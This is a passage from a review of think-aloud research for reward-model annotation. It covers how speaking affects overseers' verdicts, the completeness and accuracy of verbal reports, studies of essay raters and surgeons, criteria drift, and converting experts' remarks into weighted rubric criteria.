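A developer needs to know how many verdicts change because of talking. Comparing one silent verdict with one think-aloud verdict is not enough, because people sometimes change their verdicts even when they judge silently both times. A better experiment would have overseers judge the same pairs of answers twice, a few weeks apart. One group would judge silently both times. A second would judge silently in one round and think aloud in the other, with half the group thinking aloud first. A third would judge silently in one round and give reasons before choosing in the other, with the order split the same way.

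Suppose overseers judge the same pairs twice, and those who are silent both times choose the same answer on 85% of pairs. If those who think aloud one of the two times choose the same answer on 84%, talking has added almost nothing to their normal inconsistency. If they choose the same answer on 75%, talking has changed the outcome for at least one pair in ten.

The direction of the changes matters too. If talking reversed one verdict in ten at random, a reward model would learn weaker preferences. Two answers whose scores should differ by 2 would differ by only about 1.4, but the better one would still score higher. If most of the reversed verdicts favoured the shorter answer, the model would learn a preference for shorter answers that the overseers don't normally have. The researcher could check for this by fitting weights for accuracy and length to the silent and spoken verdicts separately,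 and looking for a shift like the one in Baranowski's study.

Some pairs should contain deliberate errors, such as the wrong weight limit for apixaban, so that the researcher can tell whether the changed verdicts were better or worse. Other pairs should differ only in tone or layout, where Wilson and Schooler's results suggest that giving reasons is most likely to harm judgment.

The silent group would have to work under the same conditions as the others. For example, in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (2016), a study of diagnosis, physicians thought aloud on the telephone with a researcher, while the control group rated the same symptoms and signs online without talking. The researchers acknowledge that any effect of talking on the ratings could have distorted their estimates of the physicians' bias. A developer who compared recorded sessions with ordinary labelling data would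 have the same problem.

A non-significant difference would not show that talking is safe, especially in a small study. The developer should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say two verdicts in 100, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the think-aloud group passed that test and its weights matched those of the silent group, the developer could record overseers during normal work and keep their verdicts. The group that gave reasons might catch more seeded errors but also favour whichever answer was easier to defend when the two differed only in tone. In that case, the developer could require reasons for factual comparisons but not for matters of taste.

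## Are the reports complete and true?

Even if thinking aloud doesn't change an overseer's verdict, the transcript may be a poor account of how she reached it. It can omit most of her thoughts without fabricating any, so researchers need to measure omission and fabrication separately.

Psychologists who study memory have a similar problem. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) distinguish input-bound scores, which divide what a person remembers by everything they were shown, from output-bound scores, which divide what they got right by everything they reported. Applied to a think-aloud report, the two scores would be:

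completeness = real thoughts reported / all thoughts that occurred

accuracy = real thoughts reported / all thoughts reported

Suppose an overseer has 20 thoughts about two answers. She says nine of them aloud, plus one she made up. Her report is 90% accurate but only 45% complete.

Researchers can't check an overseer's report directly against her thoughts, as they could check answers in a memory test against the original list of words. If she goes quiet for ten seconds, she may be thinking hard, recognising something too quickly to describe it, or thinking about something unrelated. If she says afterwards that she rejected an answer because of a wrong number, researchers have no record of her thoughts to confirm it. Russo and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to check a report given during the task without a second source of data collected at the same time. They thought fabrication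 was usually a more serious error than omission, because a researcher will analyse an invented thought as if it were real.

### What people forget straight after a task

Russo and colleagues compared concurrent and retrospective reports in the same experiment that tested whether talking changed students' answers. When students reported after each problem, half could see only their own answer and half could see the original problem. The researchers sorted the statements in 448 reports into categories and counted the statements in each.

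| Task | Statements while thinking aloud | Statements afterwards, seeing only the answer | Statements afterwards, seeing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Anagrams | 13.2 | Just under 5 | 6.3 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Raven's matrices | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Most of the problems took well under a minute. Even so, students who later described their thinking with only their answers to prompt them made fewer statements than students who thought aloud, from 25% fewer for addition to 74% fewer for Raven's matrices. Russo and colleagues took these reductions as a fairly pure measure of forgetting, because an answer gives few clues to the steps that led to it.

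In the two tasks where students followed a known procedure, those who reported from memory forgot the early steps more than the late ones. After an addition problem, they reported 82% fewer early inferences than students who thought aloud, but only 30% fewer final ones. After tasks with gambles, they reported 52% fewer early inferences and no fewer final ones. An overseer who reports from memory may likewise remember that B had the right dose but forget how she worked it out.

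The last column covers students who could see the problem again, and its results are harder to interpret. For addition, these students made more statements afterwards than others had made while adding. The article describes this as a 32% decrease, but its table shows a 32% increase. Russo and colleagues suspected that students were reconstructing their thoughts by looking at the numbers and working out what they must have thought. That is easy when a task has a standard procedure, and relative to the number made during the task, students made many more statements afterwards for addition and gambles than for anagrams and matrices.

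The addition result has another possible explanation. Talking made students less accurate at mental addition, so they may also have left out steps while thinking aloud and remembered them afterwards. The comparison treats the concurrent report as the standard, so any step missing from it looks invented when it appears in the later report. Concurrent reports do have gaps. Some of Barkaoui's essay raters, for example, said they could not voice everything.

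An overseer who types her reasons with both answers still on the screen is in much the same position as the students who saw the problem again. In the apixaban case, the physician could look back at the patient's age and weight and state the rule for halving the dose, whether or not she had used it. Her explanation would be medically correct and would look like a memory of how she made her judgment.

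Reports given afterwards seem especially likely to leave out some kinds of thought. Students who thought aloud while solving a Raven's matrix made about seven remarks per puzzle on what they could see. Those who reported afterwards made only one, even with the puzzle in front of them. They may have forgotten what they noticed, or not considered it worth mentioning. Overseers could likewise leave out their passing reactions to how an answer looks, such as "big block of text", which are among the things a developer would most like to hear.

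Russo and colleagues also showed students a replay of their own eye movements. This raised the total number of statements back to about that of the concurrent reports. But the instructions asked students to explain why they had looked where they did, so some of the extra statements were probably explanations they had just thought of.

### Checking words against eye movements

Usability researchers are more optimistic about retrospective reports. They have compared what users say with records of where they looked, and Hertzum concludes that the two match well for both concurrent and retrospective reports. Guan, Lee and Cuddihy (2006) tested retrospective reports in which users had a cue to help them remember. In 88% of cases, the parts of the screen that users mentioned matched where their eyes had rested. Another 9% were misstatements, in which users mentioned something between the places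 they had looked, and only 3% were fabrications, in which they mentioned something they hadn't looked at. The reports were equally valid for simple and complex tasks.

These results are consistent with the heavy forgetting that Russo and colleagues found. The 88% is an output-bound score, which measures how much of what users said was correct. Someone who looked at 50 things and mentioned only five, all correctly, would score 100%. Russo and colleagues counted how much people said, which is closer to a measure of completeness. Together, the studies suggest that people leave out a great deal when they report afterwards, but have usually looked at the things they mention.

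Hertzum also cites McDonald and colleagues, who found inaccuracies in just 2.4% of retrospective remarks. They checked the remarks against concurrent reports, so they would have missed any error that appeared in both. Ohnemus and Biers found that users who reported a day later talked for as long as those who reported immediately, and that their remarks were just as valuable to designers. But a remark can be valuable without being an accurate memory. For example, a user might look at the page again and notice a fault for the first time.

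Eye movements can refute a report more easily than they can confirm it. If the physician in the apixaban case never looked at the sentence with the wrong weight limit, she can't have rejected A because of it, even if she says so in the replay. If she did look at it, she may have read it without noticing the error, noticed the error but decided it didn't matter for this patient, or held it against A, as she claims. The eye tracker would record the same two seconds in each case. Nisbett and Wilson's readers had certainly seen the passage about the spilled coffee, but they misjudged how much it had influenced them.

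An eye tracker is even less useful for checking reports of thoughts about things that aren't on the screen. The physician's remark about being on the ward at three in the morning may be the most informative thing she says, but no eye movement corresponds to it. A study that counts only references to parts of the screen tests the reports where they are easiest to verify.

### A record of reading that needs no speech

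De Langis and colleagues used mouse tracking to apply this kind of check to people comparing AI answers. Participants uncovered blurred text with the mouse, and the researchers counted a section as reread if a participant returned to it for at least a second after visiting another.

Annotators reread the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected answer in 25.4%, and the prompt in 26.1%. When they reread anything, they finished with the chosen answer 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that this was a final check before submitting. If so, annotators were mostly checking that the chosen answer was good enough, rather than that they were right to reject the other one. But some may have been undecided until the last look and chosen whichever answer they had just read. Either way, an annotator who then has to justify her choice has the chosen answer's good points fresh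 in mind.

Most annotators did not go back and forth much. They made an average of 2.47 moves between sections, and visiting the prompt and both answers once already takes two. Only about 18% of annotators went from one answer to the other and back. Annotators also skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues think annotators often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading. But an answer may also lose because its best advice is in a part nobody read, and the mouse data cannot show which happened.

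In the reading record, rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with one another, and going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. The reason annotators selected from a list to explain their choice was not significantly related to agreement (p = 0.055). It is hard to conclude much from this, because the first option on the list was "More Helpful" and the task was to choose the more helpful answer.

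Mouse tracking also affects the reading it records. Of 68 people who answered a survey after a pilot, seven complained about the tracking, mainly because it slowed their reading, while eight liked it, some because they felt it kept them focused. The team accepts that reading on a blurred screen is less natural than ordinary reading. The tracking could also miss words that people had read, because a word counted as read only if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and a fast reader could take in a short word more quickly than that. The participants were crowdworkers who received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so specialists may read differently.

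A developer could still use the technique to test particular claims. If an overseer says that she compared the safety advice in both answers but uncovered it in only one, something is wrong with her report. Blurring might affect verdicts, so it would be sensible to use it on only a sample of comparisons and to include a control group that sees ordinary text.

### Do experts leave out more than novices?

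Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled program, which implies that experts should have less to report than novices. Studies of surgeons are often taken as evidence for this. These studies use cognitive task analysis, a kind of structured interview in which an analyst takes an expert through a task and asks about each action, decision and warning sign. Researchers can then judge other accounts of the task against the resulting list of steps.

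*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a study of three surgeons who taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers recorded the lessons and compared them with a list of 46 steps they had compiled by interviewing three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the list's 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 14 of its 27 actions, and 3.6 of its 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

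The same three surgeons then gave interviews. They described 44% of the steps on the list before the interviewer prompted them and 66% after, so about a third were still missing after an interview designed to find them. The surgeons may also have worked out some of the added steps instead of remembering them, because a surgeon who is asked "What would make you stop here?" can give a good answer without recalling any particular operation.

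In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues report a similar figure for a different operation. They asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into an injured femoral artery. Four described the procedure from memory and left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five others had surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them, which made their accounts more complete. The tenth had a cognitive task analysis interview and gave a much fuller account than the rest.

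Omission rates like these depend on the list that the reports are checked against. In the first study, the list came from other surgeons' verbal reports, so it may lack steps that no surgeon can describe. If it does, the true omission rate is higher. It may also include steps that a particular surgeon never takes, and leaving those out is not an omission. The list had only five decisions, so one disputed item would change the result by 20 percentage points. In the second study, the fullest account came from one surgeon, whom the researchers picked at random, and an eleventh surgeon approved it. Two people's opinion of how to do the operation is weak evidence of what everyone else forgot.

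The surgeons also weren't thinking aloud. They were teaching, or describing an operation in general, and a teacher may skip a step because it seems obvious or the lesson is short. The results are more relevant to an expert who writes a rubric from memory than to one who talks while comparing two answers. If surgeons leave out most of the decisions in an operation they perform themselves, a developer shouldn't expect an expert's first list of grading criteria to be complete.

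Research on scientists gives a better standard, because it compares people's accounts with their own work. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, studied how researchers with different levels of expertise designed experiments and evaluated the results. They could clearly describe their general strategies, such as starting with the simplest design, but omitted at least 48% of the steps they took. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (2010), Feldon found that researchers' explanations of how they solved problems in a simulated experiment were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent when the thinking was more abstract, such as building a mental model or assessing a situation. Judging whether advice suits a patient is similar, so an overseer may find it harder to describe than checking a dose.

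None of these findings shows that experts leave out more than novices. The studies of surgeons had no novices, and Feldon found omissions among people with and without much expertise. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson compared skill levels directly by recording 52 golfers thinking aloud while putting on an artificial green. Half were skilled, with an average handicap of 4.4, and half were much weaker, with an average of 23.2. The skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than the weaker ones. Both groups also said more on longer putts, and on putts from a new position under stress. If skill had made putting automatic, the skilled golfers should have had little to say, however hard the putt.

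An earlier experiment by Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had suggested otherwise. Novice golfers described about two more steps in the mechanics of a putt than experts. But Beilock and Carr had asked for a written description that would enable a friend to make the same putt, which is a request for instructions. Arsal and colleagues also point out that these golfers had made at least 70 putts before they described one, whereas golfers in a real match have only one chance to putt from each spot. In the newer study, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said about mechanics.

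According to Ericsson, experts resist automatic performance because they want to keep improving, which requires them to stay aware of what they are doing. This may be true of ambitious golfers, but it's less clear that it applies to a doctor who grades chatbot answers for extra income and doesn't particularly want to get better at it.

The golf study also counted only the thoughts people voiced. Skilled golfers may have had far more thoughts than weak golfers and left a larger share of them unspoken, so an expert's transcript could be longer than a novice's but less complete. No study described here directly measures the share of thoughts left unspoken.

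Both accounts predict that repetition on easy cases will shorten reports. A developer who wants to hear how an expert thinks should record her early in a session, on varied cases that are hard enough to need some thought, though these cases will be less typical of the training data.

### How many recordings it takes to hear a criterion

Omission is less of a problem if people leave out different things on different occasions. Suppose a criterion affects one judgement in ten, and an overseer mentions it 30% of the times it does. The chance of hearing it in any one judgement is then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. If the judgements are independent, the chance of not hearing it at all in 40 judgements is:

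(1 − 0.03)^40 = 0.97^40 ≈ 0.30

A study of 40 judgements would therefore miss the criterion about 30% of the time. The risk falls to about 5% with 100 judgements and to about five in a million with 400.

One reason to tolerate some silence is that prompting people to speak can disrupt the task. Russo and colleagues prefer an incomplete report to a disrupted task, and they recommend training people well beforehand instead of prompting them often. More recordings can make up for an occasional unspoken thought, but they can't undo the effect of an interruption on a verdict.

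Mentions can suggest that a criterion exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it affects judgements, because overseers leave out some criteria more often than others. Suppose one criterion affects about 40 of 400 judgements and overseers mention it 30% of those times, while another affects only 15 and they mention it 80% of those times. Each would come up about 12 times, so the two would look equally important in a table of codes.

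The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to mention the criterion. If instead 30% of experts mention it every time it affects them and the other 70% never do, the average is still 30%, but the risk of missing the criterion now depends on how many experts take part.

| Judgements recorded | Chance of no mention if all experts voice it 30% of the time | Chance of no mention if 30% of experts always voice it and the rest never do |
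|---|---|---|
| 40 by one expert | 30% | 70% |
| 400 by one expert | Almost zero | 70% |
| 40 by each of ten experts | Almost zero | 3% |
| 20 by each of 20 experts | Almost zero | 0.2% |

Real experts probably fall between these extremes, so for the same number of recordings, having more experts and fewer judgements from each is safer. However, each additional expert needs training and adds to the cost.

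Pooling doesn't help researchers find a criterion that nobody voices. If a confident tone sways every cardiologist but none of them mentions it, collecting 4,000 judgements instead of 40 won't reveal it. Pooling can also make a fabricated reason more convincing. If all the cardiologists learned in training that accuracy should come first, many of them may cite it to explain choices they made on other grounds, and a researcher who counted the transcripts could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

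## Can think-aloud data expose the criteria experts do not state?

Essay raters who think aloud mention features of a text that they leave out when asked what makes writing good. It is harder to show that these features affected their scores, or that the raters held them as criteria before they began. Researchers have studied this question longest in essay rating. The closest studies of AI outputs have asked experts for their criteria in interviews and workshops rather than recording them while they judge.

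### Essay raters without a scale

For *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks* (2001), Cumming, Kantor and Powers recorded ten experienced teachers in Toronto as each marked 60 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The raters scored each essay from 1 to 6 but received no scale or criteria, so they had to supply their own. Seven assessors in the United States, most with doctorates in English literature, then marked 40 essays each in the same way. A journal version appeared in 2002.

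The researchers used the transcripts to list what raters do. They coded 137 transcripts, covering 20 essays, with a version of the list that had 35 behaviours, and later merged and revised these into 27. Some behaviours help a rater understand an essay, such as summarising its ideas, and others are ways of judging it, such as assessing its logic. They also sorted the behaviours by whether they concerned the rater's own marking, the essay's ideas and organisation, or its language.

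| Behaviour | Share of coded decisions, Toronto raters | Share of coded decisions, US raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or rereading the essay | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| Assessing how much the student wrote | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Assessing reasoning, logic or development | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Considering grammar (syntax or word forms) | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Assessing organisation | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Defining or revising their own criteria | 2.5% | 3.1% |

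After marking, the raters filled in a questionnaire that asked for three qualities of especially effective writing in an exam. Of the ten Toronto raters, nine named organisation, nine named the expression of ideas, seven named accurate and fluent language, and only two named the amount of text. Yet while marking, the group assessed length more often than any other quality of the essays, which a developer who had only the questionnaire would have missed.

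This does not prove that length was an implicit criterion. The questionnaire asked about especially effective writing, whereas length may matter mainly when an essay is too short, and 66 of the 106 Toronto transcripts in the analysis were for essays that had scored 1 or 2. A rater may also mention length just to describe the essay. Cumming and colleagues did not analyse the scores, because the raters had marked different sets of essays by different standards, so nobody knows whether longer essays scored higher. Policy capturing could have shown this if all the raters had marked the same essays.

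The researchers also listed the more than 100 features of the essays that raters mentioned more than once. Some were features no one would put in a rubric, such as the writer's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and mother tongue. Again, raters may have mentioned a feature without letting it affect the score. One rater, whom the researchers call Zoey, disliked how a student had organised an essay, but then decided that this was only her personal preference and gave the essay a 6, the highest mark. If a coder had recorded only the topic of her complaint, organisation would have looked like a reason for a lower score.

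Some of the unstated criteria came from rubrics the raters had used elsewhere. One rater, Scott, noticed that he looked at content and organisation before language, "like a machine", and traced the habit to a published scale he had worked with for years. Six of the seven US raters said that earlier rubrics had strongly influenced them. Before recording its experts, a developer could therefore ask which rubrics they have used.

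Another rater, Roy, was unsure whether he was comparing the essays with one another or judging whether each writer was ready for university. The same essay could get different scores under these two standards, and the 1-to-6 scores alone would not show which one he had used. An overseer who rates an AI answer 4 out of 5 may be just as unsure whether she is comparing it with what chatbots usually produce or judging whether it is good enough for a patient.

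The list of behaviours itself needs some caution because the Toronto raters were also members of the research team. Before they recorded themselves, they read a 1990 study by Cumming that had supplied part of the starting list, so it is not surprising that they all showed the listed behaviours. The same list also fitted the US raters' transcripts, which is better evidence for it because those raters had no contact with the team during that first stage.

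The two groups did differ in emphasis. Ideas and organisation accounted for 33.6% of the US raters' coded decisions and 19.6% of the Toronto raters'. This may reflect their professions, since the Toronto raters taught English to learners. It may also reflect how they thought aloud. The Toronto raters had practised together, while the US raters received their instructions by courier. Most of the US raters read an essay quickly and then summed it up, so their reports were partly retrospective and may have left out passing reactions to grammar.

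Cumming and colleagues also suggest that writers must reach a certain level of English before assessors pay full attention to their ideas. If so, the importance of ideas would depend on the quality of the language, which a rubric with fixed weights could not express. Both groups paid more attention to ideas and organisation in high-scoring essays than in low-scoring ones. However, the published averages are hard to reconcile. Taken at face value, they imply that the Toronto raters gave ideas and organisation less than 4% of their attention in middling essays, but a transcript for one of these essays shows a rater repeatedly discussing its introduction, argument and conclusion.

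### Raters who have a scale

Overseers usually have written instructions, so it matters whether raters who have a scale still use other criteria. Tom Lumley studied this in *Assessment Criteria in a Large-Scale Writing Test* (2002). Four trained raters marked essays from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They used a scale with separate categories to score 24 texts as they normally would, then thought aloud while scoring another 24.

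Lumley found that the raters had to reconcile their overall impression of a text, its particular features, and the wording of the scale, which did not cover every problem they met. They tried to stay close to the scale, but their first impression still influenced them heavily, and Lumley could not fully determine how they settled conflicts between that impression and the scale. With training and extra guidelines, raters can still score consistently.

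An overseer with a rubric may similarly decide that an answer deserves about 7 out of 10 and then choose scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity that add up to it. The scores would look like the reasons for her verdict, even though she chose them partly to fit it. A recording might capture her raising the clarity score because the total "feels low", which the finished form would not show.

In an earlier study, *Rating Scale Impact on EFL Essay Marking* (2007), Barkaoui had a small group of teachers mark essays with a holistic scale, which asks for one overall score, and a multiple-trait scale, which asks for several. The teachers went about marking in much the same way with both scales, and the differences between teachers were larger than the differences between scales. The teachers agreed with one another more closely when they used the holistic scale. The result is tentative because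 the group was so small, but it gives a developer reason to doubt that splitting "quality" into more scores will make experts apply the same criteria.

Recordings can also show where the instructions don't tell raters what to do. In the second phase of the TOEFL research, seven Toronto raters marked new kinds of task, such as summarizing a lecture. The share of coded decisions about whether the student had completed the task rose from 1.4% to between 5.4% and 7.2%, while the share about length fell. The raters did not know how much a student could borrow from the source before it became plagiarism, or whether a note for a law class had to sound formal. One task asked for at least five sentences, and some students responded with lists of points. Even if the raters had no settled view on plagiarism, the test's designers could see from these findings that they needed to write a rule.

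### Criteria before and after seeing AI answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for AI answers in their fields. They also collected criteria from ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor, and from five language models. The human participants worked in 90-minute video interviews. For each of three prompts, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, while the interviewer asked questions such as what information an answer should include. They then read three AI answers, said what they liked and disliked, and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding to their criteria.

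This was a guided writing exercise, closer to Level 3 reporting than to classic thinking aloud. Participants did not have to choose a best answer or give the answers an overall score. The study therefore shows which criteria people write down and when, but not whether those criteria would have determined their verdicts.

The experts' first lists drew on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay people cared more about layout and plain language, and the models' criteria mostly restated the prompt. When the dietitians had seen only the prompts, they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. After reading some answers, they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Both groups of experts also added criteria about visual formatting, which neither had mentioned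 at first.

In 2024 Shankar and colleagues called this kind of change "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. Szymanski and colleagues found the same drift and noticed that the criteria of experts, lay people and models became more alike after they read the answers, because they all wrote criteria about features of those answers. After reading an answer that opened by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should state "right away" whether a product is ideal. The physician in the invented apixaban case might have picked up her preference for putting the number at the top in the same way.

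These additions may have different origins. The dietitians had listed diets to avoid before they read any answers, and one added the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. She probably already disapproved of both but hadn't thought to mention them. Another addition, that recommendations should come with a bulleted list of foods, seems more like something the dietitian saw and liked. Both additions appear in the data as criteria written in the second phase.

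Researchers could ask one group of experts to write a second list after a break, without seeing any answers, to show how many new criteria come just from having more time. They could also show some experts answers with bullet points and others the same answers in paragraphs. If only the first group asked for bullet points, that criterion would have come from the outputs.

### Experts who edit someone else's criteria

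In practice, experts may start from criteria that someone else has drafted. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks, observed about 71 hours of its work, and interviewed the developers and teaching experts. The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts at each.

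The experts edited the draft in a shared document. They then looked at chatbot answers alongside scores from an automated judge, a language model that applied the criteria. Finally, they tried the chatbot themselves. They made the wording more descriptive and clarified some criteria when they disagreed with the judge's scores. But they could not change a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed, so most of their edits were small. Trying the chatbot led to no major changes either.

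The draft may not have contained everything the experts cared about. Several had never assessed criteria before and found the task confusing. One kept thinking about what she wanted from the chatbot and had to remind herself to assess the criteria. In a think-aloud session, she could have judged the chatbot's answers directly while someone else turned her remarks into criteria. The researchers did not use think-aloud protocols, but they recommend them as one way to capture experts' reasoning in future projects.

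Experts may also have reasons to keep their criteria to themselves. One expert joked about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that was trying to take their job. Others said they trusted the university with their knowledge and would have been less comfortable helping a company. An expert who worries about being replaced could withhold a criterion from a think-aloud recording as easily as from a written list, and researchers could mistake the withheld criterion for tacit knowledge.

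If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, the developers took this as a sign that it might not be important and tried another. That makes sense for comparing two models, but we can learn little from it about what experts value, because a cardiologist would still insist on the right dose even if every model in a test gave it.

### Was there a preference to report?

All these methods assume that the expert already has criteria. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often construct a preference when asked for one. They distinguish these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, where the annotator has no view, and from ratings that go wrong because of the task, for example because the annotator misread it.

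In one dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and labelled 25 of them non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. These counts do not measure how common either type is, because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings. The labels also depend partly on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

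A think-aloud recording could help with such cases. If the person rating the Kanye answer called it "fair" in one session and "a bit of a dodge" in the other, the recordings would suggest that different considerations had come to mind. If she said nothing relevant either time, she may have had no view, or she may have had one and not voiced it.

Recordings may be even more useful when annotators are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Each may apply her own meaning consistently, so asking her to repeat her ratings will not reveal that the others interpret the word differently. Among other methods, the researchers suggest cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understand a question. Someone thinking aloud might also reveal her interpretation without being asked,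 by saying "okay, but what do I actually do?" whenever an answer offers only sympathy.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a more direct measure of how stable people's choices are. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about the person. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

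These were ordinary users judging answers for themselves, so a physician checking a dose should be more consistent. The repeat judgements could also include ties, so in some disagreements the user may have stopped caring about the difference rather than reversed their preference.

The figure of 68% does not tell us whether people had preferences. If we ignore ties, at least two very different explanations fit it exactly. In the first, everyone has a stable preference on every pair but chooses against it 20% of the time through carelessness or distraction. Two choices then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

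0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

In the second, people have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and always follow it, and they choose at random on the rest:

0.36 + (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.68

A developer should respond differently to each. If the first is true, collecting more verdicts will average out the mistakes, and it makes sense to look for the criteria behind every choice. If the second is true, nearly two thirds of an overseer's explanations would be for random choices, and any criterion she gives for those must be wrong. A third judgement of each pair would not show which is true, because both predict the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. With ten judgements, the first predicts the same answer every time on 11% of pairs and the second on 36%, but people would probably remember the pairs by then.

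### Revealed, formed or invented

When an expert mentions a criterion that isn't in any rubric, there are at least three possibilities. She may have been using it already, in which case the recording reveals it. She may have formed it while judging, perhaps because an answer had a feature she had never considered, and then used it to choose. Or she may have invented it afterwards to explain a choice she made for another reason.

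If the physician says before choosing B that she wants the number at the top, she is less likely to have invented the reason afterwards than if she says so during a replay. But she may already have been leaning towards B when she spoke, even if she spoke early in the task. Verdicts she gives in silence, both before and after the recording, are better evidence.

| Origin of the criterion | Silent verdicts before the recording | Verdict during the recording | Silent verdicts on new cases afterwards |
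|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | Follow it | Affected by it | Follow it |
| Formed while judging | Do not follow it | Affected by it | Follow it if she keeps it |
| Invented afterwards | Do not follow it | Not affected by it | Do not follow it, unless she adopts it |

To test the physician's remark, a researcher could prepare pairs of answers that are identical except that one gives the dose first and the other gives it in the second paragraph. The physician would judge 100 such pairs on different drugs some weeks before the recording and another 100 some weeks after, mixed in with ordinary pairs so that the purpose isn't obvious. If she chose the answer with the dose first about 70% of the time in both rounds, she probably already used the criterion before the recording. If she went from 50% to 70%, she probably acquired it between the rounds. If she stayed at 50%, her remark does not describe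 a general criterion, though it could still be true of that one case. With only 30 pairs in each round, a change from 50% to 70% could easily be due to chance.

A shift from 50% to 70% would not show whether the criterion had affected her choice of B. She could have invented the criterion to explain that choice, liked it, and followed it from then on. The researcher could test for this by recording several overseers as they think aloud and comparing them with a control group that works silently. If both groups shifted, reading the answers was probably enough to create the preference. If only the think-aloud group shifted, speaking had probably helped create it.

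Checking whether a criterion predicts new verdicts can rule out some invented reasons, even without a round of judgements before the recording. Criteria can also come from people's choices instead of their speech. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read people's choices and proposed features that might explain them, and a regression then gave each feature a weight. The formula predicted 72.8% of other participants' strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. If a criterion taken from a transcript adds something that the choices alone did not suggest, including it in a formula like this one should improve the predictions.

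No set of criteria could predict every choice, because people sometimes choose differently when they repeat the same comparison. If an expert's choices depart from a stable preference 20% of the time, even someone who knew all her criteria would predict only 80% of them correctly. By the same reasoning, the repeat agreement of 73.9% for strong preferences implies a limit of about 85%. If an expert's stated criteria predict 75% of her choices, a researcher should therefore measure the expert's consistency before attributing the other 25% to criteria she has not mentioned.

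In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) identified features that make a software update innovative, checked them with experts, and put them in a language model's instructions. The model labelled updates well, but it did better after further training on experts' labels. It may have learned criteria from the labels that the experts had not put into words. It may also have learned how strictly to apply the written criteria, or how common each label was. To tell which, a researcher could select the updates that the model labelled correctly only after this training and record experts thinking aloud as they judged them. If the experts kept mentioning a feature missing from the list, the researcher could add it to the original instructions and test whether the model, without the further training, labelled new updates of that kind correctly.

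## Do think-aloud data improve rubrics and reward models?

A think-aloud recording can reveal a criterion that a rubric lacks, but adding that criterion helps only if graders then pick better answers. Only one study seems to have built a scoring tool from experts' think-aloud remarks and measured how well it worked. Nobody seems to have trained a reward model on think-aloud transcripts and compared it with one trained on verdicts alone. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from research on rubrics and written reasons that experts produced without thinking aloud.

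### From a remark to a score

The physician in the invented apixaban case wanted "the number at the top" for a doctor on the ward at three in the morning. To make that comment useful to an automated grader, someone has to restate it as a requirement that an answer either meets or fails, such as "States the recommended dose in the first sentence." *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each criterion be unambiguous, test only one thing, and make sense without outside material or the other criteria.

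Some of the meaning is lost when a remark is turned into a criterion. The physician was picturing a tired doctor on a ward, but a patient who asks why her dose was halved may want the explanation first. The developer has to decide which prompts the criterion applies to, and a single remark gives little guidance.

The criterion also needs a weight. An answer's score is usually the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all of them:

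score = Σ (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not) / Σ weight

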